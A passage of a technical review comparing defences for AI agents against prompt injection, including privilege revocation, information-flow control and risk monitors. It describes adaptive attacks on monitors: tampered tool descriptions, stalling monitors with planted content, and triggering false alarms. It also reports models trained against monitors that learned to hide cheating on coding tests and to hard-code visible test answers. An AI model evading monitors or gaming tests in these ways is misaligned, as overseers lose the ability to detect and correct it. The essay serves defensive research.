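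RATION also helped when there was no attacker. When a requested web page was missing in one of Jha and colleagues' scenarios, it reduced the share of runs with unsafe behaviour from 83.3% to zero, although there were only 12 tasks.

A company with no records of honest runs can generate artificial requests and run the agent on those. Du and colleagues found that this barely changed the attack success rates. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 80.0% to 48.3% on ASB and from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn, but changed much less on AgentDojo and on DTap's telecom tasks.

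### Which part of RATION did the work?

Du and colleagues added RATION's controls one at a time, on AgentDyn and on DTap's telecom tasks.

| Controls in force | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack | Telecom: attack success | Telecom: tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 42.3% | 80.6% |
| Permitted values and per-action limits from the request | 22.4% | 59.4% | 17.2% | 79.3% |
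| Plus total limits from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% | 14.7% | 78.5% |
| Plus the list of usual tools | 5.9% | 63.6% | 6.4% | 77.0% |
| Plus thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 57.3% | 6.4% | 79.2% |

The constraints from the user's request account for 85% of the total reduction on AgentDyn and 77% on the telecom tasks. These constraints and the tool list are fixed permissions, even though RATION fits them to each task. In effect, RATION automates the principle of least privilege. Only the thresholds respond to unusual behaviour, and they account for 9% of the reduction on AgentDyn and none on the telecom tasks.

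The order of the test put the thresholds at a disadvantage because they could stop only the attacks that everything else had missed. On AgentDyn, they stopped about three quarters of those. This suggests that asking an agent to reconsider can work even after it has accepted an attacker's instructions, at least with GPT-4.1. But while the attack success rate fell by 4.5 percentage points, the share of tasks completed under attack fell by 6.3 points. Whether the thresholds are worth using depends on how much worse a successful attack is than an unfinished task.

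The total limits deserve more attention than the thresholds. They cut the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 22.4% to 9.1%. They use live information, because the program has to track what the agent has already done, but they don't require an estimate of risk. If the user allowed two emails, the program blocks the third, even if it looks harmless.

RATION never reduces an agent's privileges during a task, and it doesn't use the output of a classifier, a judge or a probe. Its results are good evidence for narrow permissions and for counting actions, but they can't show whether removing a privilege after a monitor's alarm prevents more harm than it causes. A direct test would keep RATION's fixed controls and compare three responses to the same alarm: holding the call, blocking it, and removing the privilege for the rest of the task.

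### NEXUS, ClawSentry and AgentGuard

Three other systems from 2026 combine more kinds of signal than RATION does, but mostly use those signals to decide about one action or plan at a time.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that examines an agent's plan before any of it runs. Nine rules check for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and exceeded budgets. An inspector searches the details of each call for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious addresses. A small statistical model also gives the plan a calibrated risk score between 0 and 1.

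NEXUS blocks the plan if the rules and the inspector find two or more critical violations. If they find exactly one, NEXUS blocks the plan when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. For lesser violations, it asks for confirmation or a revised plan. A score of at least 0.70 leads to a request for confirmation even if there are no violations.

In a test on 128 synthetic plans, the score changed NEXUS's response to 35 plans from asking the user to blocking, which was correct for all 35. This raised the share of plans that got the right response from 36.7% to 64.1%. The score did not change which plans NEXUS flagged. It is sensible to use an uncertain score to choose between responses, because a rule has already established that something is wrong.

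The test is weak, though. Hossain and colleagues generated the plans from nine templates, and some plans apparently appear in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, since the sets add up to 491 plans and the whole collection has 428. On 200 harder examples that didn't follow the wording of the rules, NEXUS chose the right response only 43.5% of the time. GPT-4o was right 55.5% of the time, but it took over a second per plan, compared with a fifth of a millisecond for NEXUS.

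NEXUS can also keep a record of a session's history, including the sensitive items the agent has encountered, the permissions it has accumulated, its repeated unsafe attempts and its total cost. Hossain and colleagues wrote 95 sessions in which the harm was spread over several turns. NEXUS caught the critical turn in all 95 with this record and in none without it. It raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions, but that is too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 14%. The failure without the record is informative because a monitor that judges each turn separately can't connect reading a secret in one turn with sending it out in another. The perfect score with the record doesn't predict performance elsewhere, because the system's own designers wrote the sessions. When the record indicates a problem, NEXUS asks the user to confirm but doesn't remove any of the agent's tools.

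ClawSentry protects coding agents from malicious skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to teach an agent a new kind of task. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, score each action on six things: the danger of the tool (*D*₁), the sensitivity of its target (*D*₂), the danger of the command (*D*₃), recent high-risk decisions in the session (*D*₄), the lack of trust in the agent's setting (*D*₅) and signs of injection (*D*₆). With weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *λ*, the score *S* is

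*B* = *a* × max(*D*₁, *D*₂, *D*₃) + *bD*₄ + *cD*₅

*S* = *B*(1 + *λD*₆/3)

Taking the maximum of the first three avoids counting the same danger three times. Signs of injection multiply the rest of the score, so they raise it most when the action is already dangerous. *D*₄ accumulates risk from earlier decisions, but old decisions eventually drop out, which helps an attacker who is willing to wait.

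The score mainly determines how closely ClawSentry reviews an action. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a language model reviews the ambiguous ones. A second reviewer, which can read files but not change anything, investigates what remains. ClawSentry then allows the action, blocks it, or defers it to a human. Of 8,310 events in one set of tests, 1,036 reached the first reviewer and 114 reached the second.

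The part of ClawSentry closest to narrowing is its memory of denied actions. It records each denied action's intended effect and target, then checks for other attempts to do the same thing later in the session. If it stops an agent from deleting a file of passwords with one tool, it should also stop the agent from deleting it with another, as long as it detects the attempt. A denial blocks one effect on one target but leaves the tools available. On a sample of 60 cases, removing this memory raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 19.3%, a difference of about four cases. Removing the review of each skill before its first use raised it further, to 23.7%. Wang and colleagues did not run the same comparison for the accumulated risk *D*₄.

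On the SkillsSafety benchmark, attacks on five coding agents succeeded between 33.5% and 49.7% of the time without ClawSentry and between 9.1% and 15.0% with it. The figures without ClawSentry are the benchmark's published results rather than new runs, and several researchers worked on both ClawSentry and the benchmark. When both the task and the skill were harmless, agents with ClawSentry still completed 98.7% of tasks.

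Agents completed fewer legitimate tasks when a malicious skill was present, but ClawSentry caused only part of the loss. In a separate comparison of 60 tasks, an agent completed 50.0% with a clean skill, 31.7% with a malicious skill and no protection, and 25.0% with the malicious skill and ClawSentry. The tests treated every deferred action as blocked, so a human reviewer might have recovered some of the 6.7 percentage points lost when ClawSentry was added.

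In *AgentGuard*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) present a central server that agents consult before each tool call. Its policies can refer to the agent's identity and trust level, the details of the call, its destination, and the history of the session. Rules, a language model or a human can decide whether to allow the call. A monitor could set the trust level, and a policy could deny payments whenever that level fell, which would reduce the agent's privileges during a task. At present, software on the agent's side supplies the trust level, so a company would have to move it to a place where the agent couldn't change it. Luo and colleagues report no test results.

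### The case for fixing privileges by design

Many security researchers object that access shouldn't depend on a system that is sometimes wrong. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) argue that a probabilistic defence can't guarantee that it will detect a malicious email, and that people who have to approve too many actions stop paying attention. For uses such as banking and medicine, they want rules that work whether or not the attack is detected. For example, a rule that forbids payments to unknown accounts still blocks them if an attacker rewords an email until a monitor misses it.

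CaMeL, one of the best-known systems of this kind, uses two models. One plans the task from the user's request and never sees untrusted content. The other reads the untrusted content but can't call tools. For the invoice agent, the plan might be to take the amount and account number from each email, record them, pay, and send a confirmation. The hidden text in the nineteenth email couldn't add a step that sends out the ledger, because the model that reads the email doesn't choose the steps.

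The hidden text could still cause that model to return the attacker's account number, since extracting an account number is part of the plan. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks that origin against a policy before a tool uses the data. For example, a policy could block a payment to an account number taken from an email unless the number matched one on file.

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which labels every piece of data to record whether it is trustworthy and who may see it. When the agent combines data, the result's labels are at least as strict as those of every source. If the finance and audit teams may read the ledger, and the finance and legal teams may read a contract, only the finance team may read a summary of both. A policy determines which labels each tool accepts. With suitable policies, FIDES would refuse to email the ledger outside the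 company, whatever the agent had read.

FIDES also allows a middle course between fixed and risk-adaptive permissions. It can refuse all of an agent's later payments and emails once the agent has read untrusted data. The agent then loses rights during the task, but a fixed rule removes them, without a monitor or an estimate of risk. Like Biba's low-water-mark rule, this would stop the invoice agent from paying anyone after it had read the first email.

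FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted data away from the agent where possible. It stores the data under a name that the agent can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. If the agent needs information from the contents, a separate model with no tools extracts it in a strict format, such as a number or a yes or no. A number cannot contain hidden instructions, but it can still be false. The attacker's account number would fit the format as well as the supplier's, so the company would need to check it against something other than the email.

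How much these restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contains. Forwarding today's invoices to the accountant is an example, because the agent doesn't have to read them. Carrying out the items on a to-do list is data-dependent, because the list determines the actions. If strangers can edit the list, an agent must either trust text that may be malicious or leave the task undone.

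With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. While enforcing them, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the policies switched off, attacks could succeed again, so hiding the data was not enough by itself.

### Narrowing without a risk score

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) already narrows an agent's permissions during a task, but without estimating risk. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The policy lists the tool calls the agent may make and the permitted details of each.

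Another program, called an SMT solver, then searches each proposed change for a tool call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, the change only removes permissions, and Progent applies it immediately. Otherwise, the change needs approval, so the agent doesn't automatically receive a dangerous permission even if an attacker fools the language model into proposing it.

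In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, so the agent needs approval for new tools. Once the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", Progent restricts it to sending messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent would need another permission to do that, which the approver can refuse.

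On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so a human might have little to review. But security depends heavily on who or what approves those changes. Progent can be set to accept every expansion of permissions, which would give up the guarantee, or to reject every one, which would make the Slack task impossible.

A risk-adaptive system could use the same solver. When a monitor's score rose, the system would propose a policy that prohibited payments, and the solver would check that the change only removed permissions. This would enforce a remove-only rule automatically, but a false alarm could still disrupt the agent's work.

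### What fixed permissions cost

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences. The table includes four that restrict an agent's actions. Tool Filter uses the user's request to choose a fixed set of tools before the agent reads anything else. DRIFT starts with limits on tools and their use, and adjusts them during the task. "Attacks" is the attack success rate, and "tasks" is the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack.

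| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | DTap: attacks | DTap: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 58.2% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 38.7% | 65.7% |
| Tool Filter | 3.4% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 27.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 42.8% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 28.4% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 7.1% | 64.3% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 31.1% | 63.4% |
| DRIFT | 9.2% | 68.1% | 5.4% | 30.1% | 29.2% | 58.5% |
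| RATION | 0.0% | 76.9% | 1.4% | 57.3% | 16.5% | 69.1% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL and RATION were equally secure within the margin of error, but agents completed far more tasks with RATION. On AgentDyn, agents with Tool Filter, CaMeL or Progent completed almost no tasks. Agents discover the necessary steps in AgentDyn's tasks as they work, so a policy written at the start can't anticipate them. The low attack success rates of these three defenses on AgentDyn are weak evidence of security, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to exploit.

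RATION's developers produced these figures, and some of their choices may have favoured it. RATION learned its tool lists and thresholds from honest runs of other tasks in the same benchmark, and the fixed designs didn't use those runs. Du and colleagues ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo, but on DTap they used a version that only approximates how CaMeL tracks data, so its 28.4% may not fairly measure the original. They left out FIDES, so the comparison doesn't test the middle course.

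Results from Progent's developers, Shi and colleagues, provide a partial check on whether RATION's developers, Du and colleagues, tested Progent fairly. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, a better result than the fall from 62.5% to 7.1% that Du and colleagues found. On ASB, Du and colleagues found the better result for Progent, a fall from 46.8% to 0.7%, while Shi and colleagues report one from 70.3% to 3.9%. The starting rates show that the test conditions differed, and Du and colleagues used a variant of Progent that bases its policy on the user's request. But Du and colleagues don't seem to have consistently handicapped Progent.

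A better model can matter more than the choice of defence. With no defence, GPT-5.4 completed 87.1% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, more than GPT-4.1 did with any of the defences. Better models may also lose less performance under strict rules, as the gain from GPT-4o to o1 with FIDES suggests. However, a better model does not prevent injection in every setting, since attacks on GPT-5.4 with no defence still succeeded in 43.2% of runs on ASB.

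Which defence a company should use depends on how often attacks occur, so even a perfectly fair comparison wouldn't settle the choice. On DTap, the attack success rate was 5.3 percentage points lower with Tool Filter than with RATION. But without attacks, agents completed only 29.0% of tasks with Tool Filter, compared with 80.4% with RATION. If attackers targeted 1 task in 10,000, then over 10,000 tasks Tool Filter would prevent an average of 0.053 more successful attacks than RATION and leave about 5,140 more tasks unfinished. Tool Filter would be the better choice only if a successful attack did at least as much damage as about 97,000 unfinished tasks. If attackers targeted one task in ten, that threshold would fall to about 95 unfinished tasks.

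Fixed rules disrupt the agent's work much less when they cover one dangerous privilege instead of the whole task. For example, if the invoice agent's only fixed rule required a clerk to handle payments to new accounts, the agent could still pay all the other suppliers as usual.

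## What happens when someone tries to fool or misuse the signals?

An attacker who learns how a monitor behaves can search for content it misses, so the monitor's error rates in ordinary tests may not hold for long.

A monitor that controls access can be fooled or misused in three ways. An outsider may plant content that steers the agent without raising its risk score. In the invoice example, a different version of the hidden text could still get the $4,800 paid but score like an ordinary invoice. The agent may also adapt to being watched, with no attacker involved, for example because its training rewarded runs that raised no alarms. Finally, an outsider may set off the alarm on purpose. If one suspicious email is enough to suspend payments, anyone who can write to the mailbox can stop the company from paying its suppliers, even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

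Defending against one kind of attack on the monitor can make another kind easier. For example, lowering the threshold for flagging an agent catches more disguised attacks, but it also makes honest agents easier to shut down.

### How far does reliability fall?

A fixed test uses attacks prepared without the defence in mind. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and changes the attack to get past it. Du and colleagues ran both kinds of test against RATION on telecom tasks. The fixed attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time. Two automated methods, given a description of RATION and a record of its responses, then revised the attacks over up to 200 runs per task. The revised attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time with one method and 15.7% with the other.

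Some of that increase came from stronger attacks rather than a weaker defence. Without a defence, the revised attacks succeeded in 64.5% and 42.2% of runs, compared with 42.3% for the fixed attacks. RATION therefore cut successful attacks by 85% in the fixed test, and by 81% and 63% in the two adaptive tests.

All the successful adaptive attacks relied on altered descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION's designers had assumed nobody could tamper with. In one case, the agent looked up the right bill, for $75.89, but told the user it was $80.00. RATION didn't stop this because it doesn't check answers. Du and colleagues then restored the descriptions from a trusted copy before the agent read them and restarted both attack methods. This time, each succeeded 1.2% of the time.

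In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google tested monitors for prompt injection in a similar way, using three automated methods to try to make Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number through a calendar entry. The table gives the highest success rate among the three methods, counting an attack as successful only if the monitor also missed it. The last two rows come from Kramár and colleagues and show the share of requests for help with cyberattacks that each of their detectors missed.

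| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RATION, telecom tasks | 6.4% | 12.0% and 15.7% |
| RATION with protected tool descriptions | 0.0% | 1.2% with both methods |
| Gemini 2.0 checking its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier given the untrusted content and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier given the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Google's chosen activation probe | 8.6% | 42.5% |
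| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 20.7% |

The probe and the judge missed the same share of plain requests, but the probe did much worse when another model disguised the requests as part of a story. This was a mild test because the other model rewrote each request only once. A method that revised the requests repeatedly did not do significantly better. Another probe missed only 3.9% of the disguised requests, but it flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

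In one row of the table, a classifier appears to do better against adaptive attacks. Google suspects that in such cases the defence gave the attack search poor feedback but was no more secure. The classifier still missed attacks developed against an undefended Gemini, so 68.2% is the figure to plan for. A fair test therefore needs both adaptive attacks and attacks developed against an undefended model.

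Fixed tests can also make a new model look much more secure than it is. A set of attacks that worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injection. But when Google developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar task.

Results for one model may not predict results for another. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested its own probe against adaptive attacks, selected for their low probe scores. The probe caught 65% of them on a Llama model and none on a Mistral model. In another test, the Llama probe stopped every attack but also every harmless example in the same style, so it was reacting to the style.

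The most encouraging results come from Anthropic's classifiers against weapons misuse. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack the production version for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on an earlier version. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Two of the attacks that evaded the earlier version also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. That loss would hinder someone who needs expert help, but it would do little to stop an agent from paying $4,800 into the wrong account, which takes very little skill.

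### Why the same attack can fool the agent and its monitor

A malicious email can manipulate a language model that checks it, just as it can manipulate the agent. Google's results fit this explanation. The classifier that never received the untrusted content let through at most 3.0% of attacks, far fewer than Gemini did when it checked its own response with that content in its context.

Anthropic's auto mode hides tool outputs from its judge and scans them with a separate probe. Anthropic explains that a prompt injection has to get past the probe and then lead the agent to an action that the judge finds acceptable on its own.

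Withholding the text works best when the harmful action clearly doesn't fit the user's request. In Google's test, the user had asked for a summary of a meeting invitation, which could not justify sending out a passport number. The invoice agent's user has asked for payments, so the agent's judge would also need to know whether the account number is on file.

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judge models favour models similar to themselves. A company that uses one developer's best model as both agent and judge therefore has a less independent check than it may think.

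*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) recommends giving each monitor a different source to read. In its example, three strong monitors that all read the same invoice email give no more protection than one. If each reads a different source, a forged document fools only the monitor that reads it, and even cheap models catch the fraud. For the invoice agent, one monitor could read the email, another the supplier's file, and a third the purchase order.

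The company also has to decide how many monitors must agree. Suppose an attacker can fool each of three monitors 20% of the time, either into missing an attack or into raising a false alarm, and fooling one makes it no easier to fool the others.

| Alarms needed to remove a privilege | Attacks missed | False alarms that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
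| All three | 48.8% | 0.8% |

The best rule depends on the response. The company could hold a single payment after any one alarm, which does little harm if the alarm is false, but end the task only after two alarms from different sources.

### What a revocation reveals

Each time an attacker can tell whether the system removed a privilege, they learn something about the threshold. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possible thresholds. Du and colleagues' simulated attackers learned much more, because they received the agent's full record after every attempt. Someone emailing the invoice agent would normally find out only whether the money arrived, perhaps days later.

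Attackers don't always need this feedback, because they can practise elsewhere. Some injection scanners are free to download. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studied attacks that slow monitors down and found that those developed on one open model also worked on monitors built on eight others.

Keeping revocations secret also has a drawback, since agents respect a restriction far more often when they are told about it. But a notice to the agent can leave out the score, the threshold and the sentence that caused the alarm. The clerk who reviews the case needs those details, but the agent could pass them on if it had them.

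### Training an agent against its monitor

OpenAI found that penalizing a model for bad thoughts mostly taught it to hide them, and training on a monitor's score has had a closely similar result. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a small Llama model on programming problems. The model could read one test that its program had to pass, while other tests stayed hidden, so it could earn the reward by cheating, mostly by writing the visible test's answer into the program. Without a monitor, it ended up cheating in 98.4% of its answers.

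Zhou and Tao then lowered the reward whenever a monitor's score suggested cheating. Two of their monitors estimated how early the model had settled on its answer, because a cheating model can do so almost at once. These monitors cut the model's reasoning short, had the model answer four times from that point, and counted how many answers matched its final answer. One monitor did this a quarter of the way through the reasoning, and the other averaged the results from five points. Before training, both distinguished cheating from honest answers moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.75.

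Zhou and Tao trained the model three times with each monitor, changing only the random seed. By the end, the model cheated in 9.4%, 13.3% and 15.6% of its answers in three runs, and in 88.3%, 93.0% and 93.8% in the other three. In the runs with heavy cheating, it had learned to begin with general planning and filler, which delayed the telltale answer until after the monitor's early checks. The final median score was zero in all six runs, so it could not distinguish the two groups. The average score was no more reliable. With the quarter-way monitor, it was lowest in the run with the most cheating.

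*The Obfuscation Atlas* used a similar task and found that a model trained against a deception detector sometimes stays honest and otherwise learns one of two ways to hide its deception. According to Zhou and Tao, the model stayed honest when the penalty was strong enough and the training kept it close enough to its original behaviour. Zhou and Tao's own runs used a setting in which evasion was already known to be common, so their rates of cheating are not typical of all such training. Their main point still holds, because the score alone didn't reveal which outcome had occurred.

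A company could accidentally train its agent against a monitor. An agent that loses a privilege after an alarm is less likely to finish its task. If the company later trains the agent on its successful runs, it will mostly select runs that raised no alarm, including any in which the agent misbehaved undetected. Excluding runs with revoked privileges doesn't help, because that also selects runs without alarms. The company needs evidence that it doesn't use in training, such as a second monitor or a regular comparison of the agent's payments with the suppliers' records.

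### False alarms as an attack

When a website locks an account after several wrong passwords, anyone can lock someone else out. Automatically revoking an agent's privileges creates the same opportunity. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can exploit false positives in a chatbot's safeguards to block legitimate users' requests. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* describes a planted note that leads cheap judges to refuse a correct payment, whichever source they read, although judges that resist planted instructions ignore the note.

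With the invented costs from the cost rule, a false alarm costs $10 if the company pauses payments and $200 if it ends the session. If the company runs 100 batches a day, an outsider could disrupt every one by sending 100 emails, which would cost the company $1,000 a day if it pauses payments or $20,000 if it ends the sessions. The false alarms would also make real attacks harder to notice, because a clerk who has just dismissed 99 false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

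In some of these cases, the monitor would correctly detect the hidden instruction in the email but wrongly flag the agent, which may have ignored it. The company can reduce the damage by first setting the email aside and restarting the agent from a checkpoint saved before it read the email, so that only that invoice has to wait.

Limiting automatic revocation also helps. For example, the company might require human approval once the system has ended five sessions in an hour. The limit should cover only the most disruptive responses. If it also covered holds on suspicious payments, an attacker could trigger enough false alarms to reach the limit and then send the real attack.

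An outsider who can forge the monitor's messages doesn't need to fool the monitor. A forged report of high risk would shut down an honest agent, and a forged report of low risk might hide a compromised one. The decision point should accept only signed messages, as the Shared Signals Framework requires, and the agent must have no access to the signing key. Each message should also identify the session and include a time and a sequence number, so that the decision point can detect reused or missing messages. A signature only proves who sent a score, so it doesn't help if an attacker has fooled the monitor into producing a wrong one.

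### The remove-only rule

The strongest reply to all these worries is that a fooled monitor need not make anything worse. Under a remove-only rule, the agent's privileges after each new risk estimate are

*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ₋₁ ∩ *M*ₜ

Here *P*ₜ₋₁ is the set of privileges the agent had before, *M*ₜ is the set the policy allows at the new level of risk, and ∩ means the agent keeps only the privileges in both sets. *P*ₜ can't contain any privilege missing from the original set *P*₀, however low the reported risk, so the invoice agent still can't pay more than $5,000 at a time.

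Several recent designs include such a limit. In *AgentKernel* (2026), the developer, the operator and the running system each set permissions within a signed boundary from the stage before. Later policies can deny actions inside that boundary but never allow any beyond it. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes that risk estimates should influence decisions such as when to ask for a review, but should not override firm rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that an agent's permissions change as its task does, with explicit authorization for any increase.

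*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) points out that attackers can change how likely an agent is to misuse a tool, but an agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. This protection applies only after the system has removed the tool, and an attacker who fools the monitor can prevent the removal.

The rule doesn't protect against false alarms, since an outsider who wants to stop the agent benefits when it loses privileges. Removing privileges can also make the agent less safe. If it loses all outgoing email, it may be unable to warn a clerk that it has just ordered a payment twice. The company should leave every agent some harmless way to report a problem, and perhaps to cancel its own pending actions.

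### When trust in the monitor leads to larger grants

The rule compares an agent with a monitor to the same agent without one. In practice, an operator who trusts the monitor may grant more privileges at the start, which makes *P*₀ larger.

Suppose that without a monitor, the company would let the invoice agent pay out at most $20,000 a day, all of which a successful attacker could take. With a monitor that misses 8.6% of attacks, as Google's probe did with plain requests, the company might feel safe raising the limit to $100,000. The average loss per attack would then be $8,600, less than half the original $20,000. But if attackers adapt and the monitor misses 42.5% of attacks, as the probe did with disguised requests, the average loss would be $42,500, more than twice what the company would lose with the old limit and no monitor.

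More generally, if a missed attack takes everything and a detected one takes nothing, the monitor reduces the average loss only while

new limit / old limit < 1 / miss rate

The company could multiply the limit by up to 11.6 at a miss rate of 8.6%, but only by up to 2.4 at 42.5%. Anyone who raises a limit because of a monitor should therefore base the increase on the monitor's miss rate under adaptive attack. The rates in this example come from a different task, so a company would have to measure its own.

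In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, so a monitor now approves actions that users previously approved themselves. Anthropic presents longer unattended work as one of the benefits. It also cites an outside test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded in auto mode. However, the testers had developed those attacks against an older model, and only 0.09% of them succeeded on the newer models even without permission checks. The result therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance, and it provides very little evidence of how well the monitor would resist an attacker who had adapted to it.

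Whether auto mode increased the danger depends on what users did before. They had been approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the tasks may have differed. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for people who carefully checked every action.

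Anthropic's auto mode also ignores a user's broadest standing approvals, such as permission to run any Python program, and its monitor should never approve certain actions, including sending secrets outside the company. But the monitor has to recognize such an action to block it, so that rule is weaker than removing the agent's ability to send data outside the company.

The safest policy is to choose the original permissions as if the monitor didn't exist, and to treat anything it prevents as extra protection. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes something close to this at the payroll company Gusto, where a separate gateway restricts what agents can reach before auto mode judges any action. One engineer still checks each action by hand when working on live systems. This policy gives up some of the monitor's commercial value, since an agent with fewer permissions can do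 less on its own, and companies will be tempted to relax it after a few months without incidents.

### When a monitor goes silent

A monitor can also fail by not returning a result. *From Shield to Target* found that planted content could make monitors based on language models use 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual, and could slow whole systems by a factor of up to 148. At that rate, a half-second check would take 74 seconds. One malicious document could also delay other agents sharing the monitor.

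If the system lets actions through when a check times out (failing open), stalling the monitor works as well as fooling it. An agent making a call every two seconds could make 37 unchecked calls in those 74 seconds. If the system blocks everything instead (failing closed), an attacker can use the same document to stop the company's work. *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a post by the blogger finisky, reports that Claude Code fails closed when its monitor times out or returns something unreadable, so an unreliable connection often sends users back to manual approval.

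A company can avoid these extremes by deciding in advance what each agent may do without a monitor. The invoice agent could keep reading and recording invoices, and perhaps pay up to $100 to accounts already on file, while larger payments wait for a clerk. The system should never treat a missing score as a low one. It should also limit the time and tokens each check can use, and give each agent a separate share of the monitor's capacity, so that one document can't stall every agent.

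The hardest failure to notice is a faulty monitor that keeps returning low scores. Zhou and Tao's third monitor was an activation probe that had worked well in advance tests. During training, its score stayed at about one in a billion while the model cheated in at least 95% of its answers. The score was already that low at the first recorded step, which suggests a fault rather than learned evasion. The training software had been reading the probe at a different place in the text from the one where Zhou and Tao had tested it. A company can look for such faults by regularly sending a known attack through the whole live system, using a test account with no real money. If no alarm follows, the company should treat the monitor as if it were returning no scores.
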